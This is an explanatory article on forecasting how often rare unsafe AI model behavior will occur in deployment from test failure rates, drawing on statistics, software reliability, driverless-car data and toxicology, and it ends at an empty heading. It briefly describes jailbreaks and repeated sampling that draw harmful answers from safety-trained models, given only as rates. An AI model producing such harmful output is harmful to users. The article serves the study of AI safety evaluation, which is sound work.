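# Estimating how often rare unsafe AI behavior will occur in deployment from the rates seen in tests

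## How a small failure rate becomes many failures

Before a company releases an AI model, it tests the model on hundreds or thousands of tasks and conversations and counts how often something unsafe happens. After release, people may use the model billions of times. Estimating rare unsafe behavior means using the test count to forecast how often the model will do something unsafe in use, and how likely it is to do so at all. The methods come from statistics and from toxicology and radiation protection, where scientists have long had to predict small risks to large populations from studies of small groups.

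Most of this work concerns language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text to answer written prompts. A language model usually picks each word partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a safe answer in a test and an unsafe one later.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, write that typical evaluation sets contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while models in use receive billions a day. Anthropic, the AI company where most of the researchers worked, published a summary of the research under the same title. It gives the example of a jailbreak, a prompt written to get around a model's safety training, that fails in thousands of test attempts but works after a million or so attempts in the real world. This can happen even if the model hasn't changed.

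### Terms

An *episode* is one complete run of a model on a task or conversation, in a test or in deployment. It can be as short as a single question and answer or as long as an afternoon of software work. A *failure* is an episode in which the model shows the unsafe behavior being counted. The *failure rate*, written p, is the share of episodes under stated conditions that are failures. A model has no single failure rate because the rate depends on those conditions. *Exposure*, written N, is the number of episodes that will occur in deployment over a stated period.

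A *grader*, which may be a person, a program or another model, also has to decide whether an episode counts as a failure. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) used an automated grader that scores each answer from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, and counted an answer as harmful if it scored 0.75 or above. A cutoff of 0.5 could have given a higher failure rate for the same answers.

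The failure rate and the exposure must also use the same unit. Companies tend to publish message counts, while a tester may report failures per conversation. If conversations average ten messages, a billion messages make up 100 million conversations, so multiplying a per-conversation rate by the message count would overstate the number of failures tenfold.

### Expected failures and the chance of at least one

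Give each episode a score of 1 if it ends in a failure and 0 if it does not. The average score of one episode is then p. The number of failures is the sum of N such scores, and the average of a sum equals the sum of the averages, so

expected number of failures = N × p.

The chance of at least one failure is easiest to reach from the other side. A single episode passes without failure with probability 1 − p. If the episodes are independent, meaning that the outcome of one carries no information about the outcome of another, all N of them pass with probability (1 − p)^N. Hence

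chance of at least one failure = 1 − (1 − p)^N.

When p is small, (1 − p)^N is very nearly e^(−Np), where e is about 2.718. The chance of at least one failure therefore depends almost entirely on Np, the expected number of failures.

If the failure rate is one in a million and the exposure is one million episodes, the expected number of failures is one, but the chance of at least one failure is 63%. The expected number is the average over many imagined repeats of the same million episodes. About 37% of those repeats would contain no failures, 37% would contain one, 18% two, and 8% three or more.

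In a footnote, Angell and colleagues use the same numbers and approximate the chance of at least one harmful output by the expected count, Np, which comes to 1. This approximation is accurate when Np is far below one. At an Np of 0.01, it gives 1%, and the exact chance is 0.995%. It becomes inaccurate as Np approaches one. They are correct that a million daily queries would produce an average of one harmful output a day.

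With the failure rate held at one in a million, the two quantities grow like this:

| Episodes | Expected failures | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 1 million | 1 | 63% |
| 3 million | 3 | 95% |
| 10 million | 10 | 99.995% |
| 100 million | 100 | all but certain |

The top row, a thousand episodes, is roughly the size of an ordinary safety test, and about one in a thousand such tests would reveal this failure. If the bottom row is one day's use, the same model produces about 100 failures a day, usually between 80 and 120, and about 36,500 a year. To have a 99% chance of no failures that year, the model would need a failure rate of around three in ten trillion episodes, which is far too low for any developer to check by running episodes and counting failures.

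Which of the two numbers matters depends on the harm. For harms that add up, such as bad medical advice or deleted files, the expected count is the natural measure, and a developer can weigh it against the benefits of the service. Jones and colleagues are more concerned with high-stakes cases in which one failure could be catastrophic. In those cases the chance of at least one failure is the more useful number, because a hundredth failure adds little to the harm from the first.

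### How large the exposure is

An exposure of 100 million episodes a day is realistic for a leading service. United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT* reports that OpenAI's ChatGPT was receiving over 2.5 billion messages a day by mid-2025. By August, OpenAI was reporting more than 3 billion a day and about 700 million weekly users, according to Newsio's *OpenAI’s ChatGPT to hit 700 million weekly users* (2025).

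A daily message count for late 2026 has to be estimated from user numbers. CTV News reported 900 million weekly users in late February 2026, and OpenAI announced 1.2 billion in September. If each weekly user still sends as many messages as in August 2025, that makes about 5 billion messages a day. This estimate may be low, since OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) found that people send 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than at the start. It may also be high. Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* points out that OpenAI's method can count one person several times, and that nobody outside the company knows when its public totals began to include logged-out visitors.

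Still, 5 billion messages a day would make up 100 million episodes even if the average conversation had 50 messages. At a failure rate of one in a million *per message*, there would be 5,000 failures a day.

N should count only situations like those tested, so it is often smaller than total traffic. If testers measured a failure rate on requests for dangerous chemistry, N is the number of such requests, which are a small part of what people send. Similarly, a model can misuse a password only in episodes where it has access to one. Multiplying a rate from hostile or unusual tests by all 5 billion messages therefore gives an alarming but meaningless number.

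A count of failures is just as hard to interpret without the exposure. Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Scoop* that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents. If, for illustration, 30,000 of them were failures by AI models, the rate would be one in 100,000 over 3 billion episodes, or one in 100 million over 3 trillion. The harm already done would be the same in both cases, but the models would fail far less often per episode in the second, so the forecasts for a new product with its own exposure would differ.

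### Averages, and failures that arrive together

The rate p in N × p is an average over all episodes, and the rates for individual prompts can be very different from it. A prompt's *elicitation probability*, a term from Jones and colleagues, is the chance that the model produces the behavior when it answers that prompt once. When these probabilities differ between prompts, the expected number of failures is their sum, and the chance of at least one failure is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ), with one factor for each prompt. If every probability is small, this chance is nearly the same as the one calculated from the average.

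Many prompts that look safe have small probabilities of this kind. Angell and colleagues gave 313 harmful requests, without jailbreaks, to five small safety-trained models. With one answer per request and randomness switched off, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When they switched randomness on and sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74% of the requests drew at least one harmful answer.

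Some of those hits may be grader mistakes. By the same formula, a grader that wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000, at random, would flag at least one answer for 63% of requests even if the model never failed. But random mistakes at that rate can hardly be the main explanation, because the same grader flagged at least one answer for only 17.9% of the requests when the model was Olmo-3-7B.

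The expected number of failures is N × p even when failures cluster, provided p is the true average rate, because the average of a sum is always the sum of the averages. The chance of at least one failure, however, depends on whether failures are independent.

Suppose a model runs 100 million episodes a day. On 99 days out of 100 it never fails, and on the remaining day a faulty software update raises its failure rate to one in 10,000. The average rate is still one in a million, and the expected number of failures is still 100 a day. But the chance of seeing any failure on a given day is only about 1%, whereas the independence formula gives nearly 100%. When failures occur, there are about 10,000 on the same day. A tester who sampled only ordinary days would find none, however many episodes they ran.

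Milder clustering is probably common. One user who finds a working jailbreak may run it a hundred times from a script, and thousands of customers may rely on the same flawed instructions. If failures always came in bursts of 100, an expected count of 100 a day would mean an average of one burst a day, and 37% of days would have no failures.

People also react to failures. Suppose a company shuts a model down immediately after its first failure. Over a million planned episodes with a failure rate of one in a million, the chance of at least one failure is still 63%, because the shutdown can't prevent the first one. But there can be no second failure, so the expected number of failures drops from 1 to 0.63. N × p still gives the expected number if p is the average rate over all million planned episodes, including those the shutdown prevented, but the rate from the original test is no longer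 that average.

### Volume, conditions and model

Going from a test result to a forecast can involve three different changes, and it helps to keep them apart.

A change of *volume* means more episodes of the same model under the same conditions. The formulas above can handle only this kind of change, and when the failure rate is known, the calculation is simple arithmetic. In practice, a test gives only an estimate of the failure rate or an upper bound on it, and the uncertainty in that figure carries over to the forecast.

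A change of *conditions* means that the episodes in deployment differ from those in the test. Users ask about other things, write in other languages, connect the model to other software and try tricks that no tester thought of. Jones and colleagues assume that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution, so that they can study the effect of volume alone. They note that data from a beta test, a trial release to a limited group, can reduce the difference between test and deployment queries but cannot show how use will change later.

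The failure rate in use can differ widely from the rate in tests. Angell and colleagues found that rewording a query without hostile intent could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. In the earlier example of 100 failures a day, the actual number would be 10,000 if conditions in use made failures 100 times more likely than in the test, and one if they made failures 100 times less likely. A more precise estimate of N would not make up for an error of that size.

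A change of *model* means that the forecast is for a different system from the one tested, usually a more capable successor. N × p cannot predict the new model's failures, because p was measured on the old one. Two models with similar scores on a small test can have very different rates of rare failure. In the experiment with 313 harmful requests, Phi-4 answered 1.0% of them harmfully on a single try, and Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6%. After 10,000 tries per request, the figures were 27% for Phi-4 and 74% for Llama-3.1-8B.

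In real forecasts, the model, the tasks and the number of episodes often all change between testing and deployment. For example, a developer tests one version of a model on artificial tasks, releases a slightly later version to the public, and then cites the test rate as if only the number of episodes had grown.

Toxicologists have long had to estimate risks too small to observe directly in tests. A regulator may want to keep the added lifetime cancer risk from a chemical below one in a million, because a risk of that size would cause 300 cases among 300 million people. A standard rodent cancer study uses around 50 animals of each sex at each dose, so it would almost certainly show no effect at that level of risk. Researchers therefore give the animals doses far above what people receive, so that tumors appear. They then estimate the risk at low doses using a dose-response curve, which relates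 the amount received to the probability of harm. AI testers do something comparable when they attack a model with prompts much more hostile than ordinary ones. The comparison is limited because the hostility of a prompt, unlike a dose, has no agreed scale.

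## What a limited number of tests can show

Suppose a developer runs a model through 3,000 test episodes and sees no failures. The observed failure rate is zero, but a model that fails on average once in 10,000 episodes would also pass this test about three times in four, so the result is only weak evidence against that rate. The developer can still calculate how high the rate would have to be for a result with no failures to be surprising.

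### When no failures appear

As before, n independent episodes all pass with probability (1 − p)^n. Statisticians usually call a result surprising when its probability is below 5%, so the highest rate that remains plausible solves

(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

For small p the left side is very nearly e^(−np), and e^(−3) is about 0.05, so

p ≈ 3/n.

By the *rule of three*, the failure rate could still be as high as about one in 1,000 after 3,000 runs without a failure. At that rate, 100 million episodes would contain about 100,000 failures, though the true number could also be zero.

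The 95% means that if the rate were above one in 1,000, more than 95% of tests this size would turn up at least one failure. It doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that this particular model's rate is below the bound. A stricter standard of 99% gives a bound of 4.6/n. A standard of 50% gives 0.7/n, and the car industry sometimes uses that standard for components, according to Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety* (2016), a RAND Corporation study of driverless cars.

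The rule also gives the number of test episodes a developer would need. To be 95% confident that 100 million episodes in deployment will produce fewer than one failure on average, the developer must show that p is below one in 100 million, which takes 300 million test episodes with no failures. For a deployment of any size, this standard requires three times as many test episodes as users will run.

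### When a few failures appear

With k failures in n runs, the best single estimate of the rate is k/n. The usual range around it is the exact binomial interval, also called the Clopper–Pearson interval. Its upper end is the rate at which k or fewer failures would have a 2.5% chance, and its lower end is the rate at which k or more would have a 2.5% chance. The more familiar formula based on the bell curve is unreliable for small counts, and after a single failure its range extends below zero.

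For a test of 3,000 independent runs, the exact intervals lead to these forecasts:

| Failures in the test | Best estimate for 100 million episodes | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33,000 | 840 to 190,000 |
| 3 | 100,000 | 21,000 to 290,000 |
| 10 | 330,000 | 160,000 to 610,000 |
| 100 | 3.3 million | 2.7 to 4.0 million |

The ends of the confidence interval differ by a factor of more than 200 after one failure and about four after ten. The relative precision depends almost entirely on the number of failures, so more runs help mainly by producing more failures. Kalra and Paddock calculate that estimating a rate to within 20% takes about 96 failures. For a behavior that occurs once in a million episodes, that means about 96 million episodes, and rarer behaviors take even more.

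### What the tester believed beforehand

Unlike these calculations, Bayesian statistics uses what the tester knew before the test. It starts with a probability distribution over possible failure rates, called the *prior*, which describes what the tester believed beforehand, and updates it with the results.

If the prior treats every rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely, 3,000 clean runs leave a 95% probability that the failure rate is below one in 1,000. The rule of three gives the same bound, but here the 95% is a probability about the model's failure rate itself. The Jeffreys prior, another standard choice, puts more weight near 0 and 1, and the same data then give a bound of 0.64 in 1,000, or 64,000 failures in 100 million episodes. Both priors are meant to represent knowing very little, yet with no failures in the data, switching from the first to the second lowers the bound by about a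 third.

In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) used a prior of this kind and found that a program that has run for t hours without failure has only an even chance of running another t hours without one. By the same formula, a model with 3,000 clean episodes has an even chance of completing the next 3,000 without a failure. Its chance of completing 100 million more is 3,000 divided by 100,003,000, or about 3 in 100,000.

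They admit that such an ignorant observer is unrealistic, so they also work backwards. They suppose that a program must have an even chance of lasting a million hours and has passed a 1,000-hour test, then calculate what an observer must have believed before the test to conclude that the program meets the requirement. In one of their solutions, the observer already gave the program a 45.8% chance of lasting a million hours, and the test raised that only to 50%.

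### Very high reliability

Littlewood and Strigini were writing about software for aircraft, railways and nuclear plants, where requirements such as at most one catastrophic failure in a billion hours were common. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a NASA paper from the same year, Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test a flight system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. At that rate, the average time to the first failure is about ten billion hours, or more than a million years for a single copy. Even 10,000 copies running side by side would need 114 years.

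Developers could try to get around the limits of testing by fixing each fault as it appears and extrapolating the improvement. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from a real program whose failure rate had dropped as programmers removed its first few bugs. If the trend continued, the program would reach the target failure rate after 23 bugs were removed, but finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years, because the big faults show up early and the remaining ones rarely cause failures. Littlewood and Strigini add that a repair can introduce a new fault of any size, so the only way to trust the repaired program is to run it for a long time again. A developer who retrains a model after every failure in testing has the same problem, because the earlier clean runs came from a different model.

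Butler and Finelli note an exception for slow systems, which testers can check much faster than they operate. If a system receives one input a month and testers can run an input in a tenth of a second, demonstrating the same reliability takes 16 days. AI models partly fall under this exception, because a developer can run many copies of a language model at once. At a cent per episode, the 3 million failure-free runs needed to bound a failure rate at one in a million cost $30,000. If each episode is a long software task costing $10, they cost $30 million, and every new version needs its own test. The practical limit therefore depends on how long the episodes are as well as how rare the failure is.

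Another reply is to make better use of what engineers know before the test. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) argue that an assessor can rarely justify a complete prior but may be able to justify one statement about it, such as 90% confidence that the failure rate meets some target. Their method, conservative Bayesian inference, finds the prior that fits this statement and gives the least favorable conclusion. If no failures occur in the test, that prior puts 90% of the probability exactly at the target rate and the other 10% just above the rate the assessor wants to rule out.

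Suppose the target for an AI model is one failure in 100,000 episodes, and the developer wants 95% confidence that the rate is below one in 1,000. If the developer is already 90% confident that the model meets the target, the odds are 9 to 1. Confidence of 95% means odds of 19 to 1, so the test has to multiply the odds by about 2.1. That takes around 750 runs without a failure, a quarter of what the rule of three requires. If the developer starts with only 10% confidence, the test must multiply the odds by 171, which takes about 5,200 such runs. In both cases, no number of failure-free runs can support a claim that the rate is below one in 100,000, because the prior gives no reason to believe the rate is lower than the target.

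One of the paper's authors defended this approach in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a discussion on a system-safety mailing list, arguing that nobody would develop a car without precautions that justify some confidence before it drives. That seems right for cars. Zhao and colleagues have in mind simple backup systems that engineers can verify separately, such as one that brings the car to a safe stop. A simple permission system around a language model might justify some prior confidence in the same way, but such confidence is harder to justify for the model itself.

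A developer's good track record gives only limited support for expecting its next model to meet the same target. If its last five models all met the target and nothing else is known, the chance that the next one will too is 6 in 7, according to a formula in Littlewood and Strigini's paper. They think even this is probably optimistic, since it assumes that the new product resembles the old ones.

Zhao and colleagues show that a prior chosen as the worst case for one question, such as whether the failure rate is below a bound, can give an overly optimistic answer to another, such as how many failures to expect.

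### Repeated runs on the same prompt

Everything so far assumes that n counts independent episodes. AI tests often run each prompt many times, and 100 runs on each of 30 prompts are not 3,000 independent runs.

Suppose that 5% of the prompts users send each have a 10% chance of eliciting a failure, and that the model never fails on the rest. The overall failure rate is then 0.5%. A test that runs 3,000 different, randomly chosen prompts once each would find 15 failures on average, and its chance of finding none is about 3 in 10 million. A test that runs 30 randomly chosen prompts 100 times each would almost certainly find a failure if any of those prompts could elicit one, but there is a 21% chance (0.95^30) that none of them can. About one such test in five would therefore find no failures in 3,000 runs, even though the model would fail about 500,000 times in 100 million episodes. That rate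 is five times the 0.1% upper limit that the rule of three gives for 3,000 runs without a failure.

The same calculation works with prompts as the unit. If 30 prompts produce no failures, up to 9.5% of all prompts could still be vulnerable. If the model always fails on vulnerable prompts, its failure rate could also be as high as 9.5%, and running each prompt 100 times instead of once does not lower that bound.

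Survey statisticians handle the cases in between with an effective sample size. For 100 runs on each of 30 prompts it is

3,000 / (1 + 99ρ),

where ρ is the correlation between two runs of the same prompt. It is 0 if all prompts have the same elicitation probability, and 1 if each prompt always fails or always passes. In the example ρ is about 0.095, and the 3,000 runs are worth about 290 independent ones. Unfortunately, a tester who has seen no failures has no way to estimate ρ from the test.

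Different prompts can be related too. If a tester generates 3,000 prompts from 30 templates, the effective sample size may be closer to 30. Ordinary software has the same problem, because one input often resembles the last. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) calls the assumption of independence "only approximate, at best" for successive decisions by a car's safety monitor. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) accounts for the dependence by adding a second unknown, the chance that a run fails if the previous one failed.

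Running one prompt repeatedly is the right way to measure its elicitation probability, which is the chance that it produces the unsafe behavior on a given run. If a tester has 3,000 runs and wants to estimate the failure rate across all use, running 3,000 different prompts once each is more informative than repeating a smaller set.

### When the grader makes mistakes

Looking back at their earlier argument, Littlewood and Strigini wrote in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) that cheap computing had made very long tests possible. The doubt was now whether testers could trust the test setup and the *oracle*, the mechanism that decides whether each output is correct, which in AI testing is the grader.

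Let f be the grader's false-positive rate, the share of harmless episodes it wrongly flags, and let s be its sensitivity, the share of real failures it catches. The share of episodes it flags is then

s × p + f × (1 − p).

Suppose a model fails in one of every 100,000 episodes (0.001%), and a grader catches every failure but also flags 0.1% of harmless episodes. In a million episodes, the grader would flag about 10 real failures and about 1,000 harmless episodes. A model that never fails would also get about 1,000 flags, and that number typically varies by about 32 by chance, so 10 extra flags would be too few to distinguish the two models. A tester who counted every flag as a failure would overestimate the first model's failure rate about a hundredfold.

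Subtracting the expected false positives doesn't help much. If the grader's false-positive rate were 0.101% instead of 0.100%, the difference alone would account for all 10 extra flags. Measuring the rate that precisely, to within 1% of its value, would take about 38,000 false positives, from about 38 million episodes already known to be harmless.

Checking the flags is far easier. An expert who is much more accurate than the grader can read 1,010 flagged episodes and pick out the 10 real failures.

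Missed failures are worse, because they lie among the 999,000 episodes that nobody rereads. If the grader catches 60% of failures, a count of confirmed failures will be 40% too low on average. Dividing by 0.6 corrects this, but the tester first has to measure the grader's sensitivity. If the grader caught 12 of 20 known failures, the exact interval for its sensitivity runs from 36% to 81%, so the true count could be 1.2 to 2.8 times the observed one. The known failures are also likely to be obvious ones, since someone noticed them. Sensitivity also matters when a test finds no failures. If the grader catches half of all failures, the upper bound from the rule of three rises from 3/n to 6/n.

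The record should also count each kind of failure separately. Salako and Muhammad consider a car's safety monitor that made four mistakes in 50,000 decisions: two needless interventions and two missed dangers. They found that an assessor who knows only the total number of mistakes can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions even while trying to be cautious. Their calculations assume that each decision is labeled correctly, which is hard to ensure. For example, when a monitor brakes and nothing happens, someone has to work out whether the car would have crashed otherwise.

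### Driverless cars

Driverless cars are a useful test of these ideas because their failures are easy to define and one company's cars have now driven a very long way. In 2016, when Google's test fleet had covered about 1.3 million miles, Kalra and Paddock asked how many miles it would take to show that such cars are safe. Human drivers in the United States had caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. By the rule of three, driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they are no deadlier than human drivers. For reported injuries, which are about 70 times as common, they would have to drive 3.9 million miles without an injury.

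Those figures assume that the cars have no failures. Kalra and Paddock calculated that cars with some failures would have to drive 161 million miles to show an injury rate 20% lower than that of human drivers, and 11 billion miles to show the same for deaths. Those distances would give the test an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 500 years to cover 11 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove safety by test-driving before release.

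The prior makes a large difference here too. Zhao and colleagues found that 69 million miles without a death would be enough to show that a self-driving car is as safe as human drivers, given 90% prior confidence that it is a hundred times safer, but that 476 million would be needed with 10% prior confidence. A death also raises the requirement. For a stricter claim of about 4 deaths per billion miles, the method requires 3.9 billion miles after one death, even with the 90% prior.

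Waymo, the company that grew out of Google's project, has published crash data covering 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. Most of those miles came from carrying passengers, after the company had used other evidence to decide that its cars were ready. Waymo compares its crashes with those human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The counts below are calculated from its published differences and percentages. The intervals are calculated as if the human figure were exact, which is reasonable because human drivers covered billions of miles.

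| Outcome | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash with any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% (79% to 85%) |
| Crash with an airbag deployed | 437 | 80 | 82% (77% to 85%) |
| Crash with a serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% (85% to 99%) |

Chance cannot explain differences of this size. Waymo's cars had only three serious crashes where human drivers would have had 58, and even a count that small is enough to rule out chance, because it is hard to reconcile with a true average above nine. Unreported crashes don't explain the injury result either. Waymo raises the human figure because an estimated 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police, but without that adjustment the reduction would still be about 74%. Waymo's mileage is enough to establish that, for these outcomes and on the roads where it drove, its cars crashed less often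 than human drivers did.

Waymo's 271 million miles are too few to show whether its cars kill fewer people than human drivers do. At the national rate, human drivers would have caused about three deaths over that distance. If Waymo's cars had been involved in none, the 95% upper bound on their death rate would be almost exactly the human rate. With one death, the interval would run from 0.01 to 2.1 deaths per 100 million miles, or from about a hundredth of the human rate to nearly twice it. Waymo says it has too few miles for a meaningful comparison and does not report fatal crashes separately. The large drop in serious injuries is a good reason to expect fewer deaths, but that inference depends on deaths and serious injuries having similar causes.

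The comparison also leaves out freeways and covers only cities that get little snow. An overall average can also hide differences between places. Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) reports on an independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety of about 50 million Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024. Police-reportable crashes were 68% less frequent overall than for human drivers, but in Austin they were more frequent.

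Waymo also combines miles from many versions of its software. This gives a larger count, but the newest version drove only some of those miles. Zhao and colleagues calculated how much more testing a new version could need. Suppose the old version has driven 69 million clean miles, enough to support the claim that it matches human drivers. If engineers are certain that the new version is no worse, it needs no further testing. If they are 99% confident, it needs another 19 million clean miles, and at 80% it needs about 170 million.

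## How toxicologists extrapolate from high doses to low doses

Toxicologists use high doses because a group of 50 animals cannot reveal a risk of one in a million. If none of 50 untreated mice develops a tumor, at least five of 50 treated mice must develop one before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. If the chemical did nothing, five tumors among the 100 mice would all fall in the treated group 2.8% of the time, and four would do so 5.9% of the time. An experiment of this size can therefore detect a tumor rate of about 10%. Larger experiments can detect lower rates, but *"Safety" Testing of Carcinogenic Agents* (Mantel and Bryan, 1961) puts the practical limit at around 1%.

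Mantel and Bryan worked at the US National Cancer Institute and wanted a rule for setting safe doses of chemicals that cause cancer. They argued that nobody can demonstrate absolute safety, and that insisting on it backfires because officials end up accepting a test of 100 animals with no tumors as proof. They proposed treating a risk of one in 100 million as "virtual safety." By the 99% version of the rule of three, demonstrating it directly would take about 460 million mice without a tumor. Even that experiment might fail, because a few of so many mice would develop something unusual and nobody could rule out the chemical as the cause.

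So experimenters raise the dose instead. *Estimating Upper Confidence Limits for Extra Risk in Quantal Multistage Models* (Bailer and Smith, 1994) describes the usual design of US National Toxicology Program experiments. Four groups of 50 animals receive none, a quarter, half and all of the maximum tolerated dose, which is roughly the most that animals can take for life without other severe effects.

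Some animals develop tumors without any chemical, so toxicologists usually work with the *extra risk*,

[P(d) − P(0)] / [1 − P(0)],

where P(d) is the probability of a tumor at dose d. If 20% of untreated animals and 28% of treated animals get tumors, the extra risk is 8/80, or 10%. The *point of departure* is the lowest dose at which the data still support an estimate of the response. It is often the dose with an extra risk of 10%. Below it the toxicologist needs a curve, and the data no longer show which one is right.

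### Four curves

Mantel and Bryan used the *log-probit* curve,

P(d) = Φ(a + b log₁₀ d),

where Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve that lies below x standard deviations from its center. One way to justify it is to suppose that every animal has a tolerance, a dose above which it gets a tumor, and that the logarithms of these tolerances follow a bell curve. The slope b then measures how alike the animals are. Laboratory mice come from inbred strains, so nearly all of them respond within a narrow range of doses and the slope is steep. People vary much more.

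For that reason Mantel and Bryan extrapolated with a slope (b) of 1 instead of the slope they saw in the data. At that slope, a tenfold cut in dose lowers the response by one standard deviation. Poisons typically have slopes of 10 to 50 on this scale, antibiotics about 3 and some virus tests about 2, so 1 seemed shallow enough to be safe. The rule is conservative as long as the average slope between the tested dose and the safe dose is at least 1.

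For example, if none of 100 mice gets a tumor, the 99% upper bound on the risk at that dose is 4.5%, which corresponds to a point 1.695 standard deviations below the center of the curve. A risk of one in 100 million corresponds to a point 5.612 standard deviations below the center. The difference is 3.917, so the safe dose is the tested dose divided by 10^3.917, or about 8,300. With 10 tumor-free mice the divisor is 190,000, and with 1,000 it is 1,000. A company could get a higher permitted dose by testing more animals.

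The *one-hit* curve came from research on radiation, in which a single particle can damage a cell's DNA. If one hit is enough to cause a tumor and the average number of hits is λd, the chance of escaping them all is e^(−λd), so

P(d) = 1 − e^(−λd).

At low doses this is very nearly λd, a straight line through zero.

A cell may instead need several changes before it turns cancerous. In the *multistage* curve, each change happens at a rate that rises in a straight line with the dose. Multiplying the rates together gives a polynomial:

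P(d) = 1 − exp(−q₀ − q₁d − q₂d² − … − q_k d^k).

None of the q's can be negative. The term q₀ accounts for the tumors that appear without the chemical. At very low doses, the extra risk from the chemical depends mainly on q₁, because d² and the higher powers shrink much faster than d. If q₁ is zero and q₂ is not, a tenfold cut in dose reduces the extra risk a hundredfold.

The *Weibull* curve,

P(d) = 1 − exp(−c d^m),

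has a statistical justification. A tissue contains a great many cells, and a tumor can start from whichever gives way first. Under fairly general conditions, the smallest of many independent tolerances follows this distribution. With m = 1 it is the one-hit curve, and with m = 2 it is a purely quadratic one. With m below 1 it rises steeply at first and then flattens. That can happen when an enzyme converts the chemical into its harmful form and is already near full capacity at the tested doses, so that higher doses add little.

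### The same 10% response, extrapolated four ways

Suppose every curve gives a 10% extra risk at the point of departure, and people receive a dose 10,000 times smaller. If dose is measured in units of the point of departure, λ for the one-hit curve is −ln(0.9), or 0.105, and the risk at the smaller dose is 0.0000105. For the log-probit curve with a slope of 1, the dose that gives a 10% response lies 1.28 standard deviations below the center, and four tenfold reductions move it to 5.28 below.

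| Curve | Risk at 1/10 of the dose | At 1/100 | At 1/10,000 | Cases among 300 million people at 1/10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weibull, m = 0.5 | 3.3% | 1% | 1 in 1,000 | 316,000 |
| One-hit | 1% | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 3,200 |
| Log-probit, slope 1 | 1.1% | 1 in 1,900 | 6 in 100 million | 19 |
| Purely quadratic | 0.1% | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1 billion | 0.3 |

The lowest and highest estimates differ by a factor of a million. But a test on 50 animals at a tenth of the dose could barely distinguish the curves. The expected number of tumors is below one under three of the curves and 1.6 under the Weibull curve. Even if the Weibull curve were correct, a group of 50 would have no tumors about one time in five.

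A straight line from the point of departure, often called the cautious choice, is cautious only if the true curve bends upward between zero and that point. Here the line gives a risk 10,000 times higher than the quadratic curve but 100 times lower than the Weibull curve with m = 0.5. That Weibull curve has an infinite slope at zero, which is hard to believe of any chemical, but its shape is quite possible over part of the range.

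Statistical confidence limits don't remove the problem, because they can depend heavily on how they are calculated. Bailer and Smith fitted the multistage curve to data on female mice exposed to the industrial chemical 1,3-butadiene, then used two standard methods to calculate a 95% upper limit on the extra risk of a heart tumor. At 2 parts per million (ppm) the limits were 1.4 in 1,000 and 5 in 100,000, a 27-fold difference. At 0.02 ppm they differed about 2,700-fold. The best-fitting curve had no linear term, but the method that gave the higher limit finds the highest risk consistent with the data, which allows a linear term too small to notice. The other method simulates the experiment a thousand times. The linear term must have been zero in nearly all of the simulations, because the limit fell a hundredfold with each tenfold cut in dose. For lung tumors, which rose in a straight line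 over the observed doses, the two methods agreed to within about 10%.

### Fitting the data well is not enough

Collecting more data on how people differ in sensitivity may not show which curve to use at low doses. In 2008 a committee of the US National Research Council recommended, for certain chemicals, fitting a log-normal distribution to these differences and using its tail to estimate the risk at low doses. *Issues in Using Human Variability Distributions to Estimate Low-Dose Risk* (Crump, Chiu and Subramaniam, 2009) compares the log-normal distribution with a gamma distribution for the committee's own example, sodium azide. The two curves agree fairly closely over most of the observable range, but at the dose where the log-normal curve gives a risk of 1 in 100,000, the gamma curve gives 1 in 100.

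The gamma distribution was chosen for mathematical convenience, so the thousandfold gap is not the worst case. A curve could match the log-normal curve exactly down to the dose that gives a 1% risk, then fall to zero risk at half that dose.

The data don't favor the log-normal distribution either. The researchers fitted three distributions to 198 sets of measurements of how human bodies absorb and clear chemicals. The log-normal fitted best in 38 sets, the gamma in 77 and a variant of the gamma in 83, usually by very small margins.

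Defenders of the log-normal sometimes cite the central limit theorem, which implies that the product of many independent factors tends toward a log-normal distribution. But the tails converge more slowly than the middle. In one of the constructed cases in the 2009 paper, sensitivity is the product of ten independent, identically distributed factors, which is close to the best case for the theorem. The log-normal approximation is close for risks between 10% and 90%, but it gives a risk of 1 in 100 million where the true risk is 1 in 100,000.

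Crump and colleagues revived the old term "transscience" for questions like this, which scientists can pose but cannot answer. They still expected that drawing a straight line from a well-chosen point of departure would be the least uncertain way to set an upper bound, because linearity is the only low-dose shape that some general theory supports.

### The ED01 study

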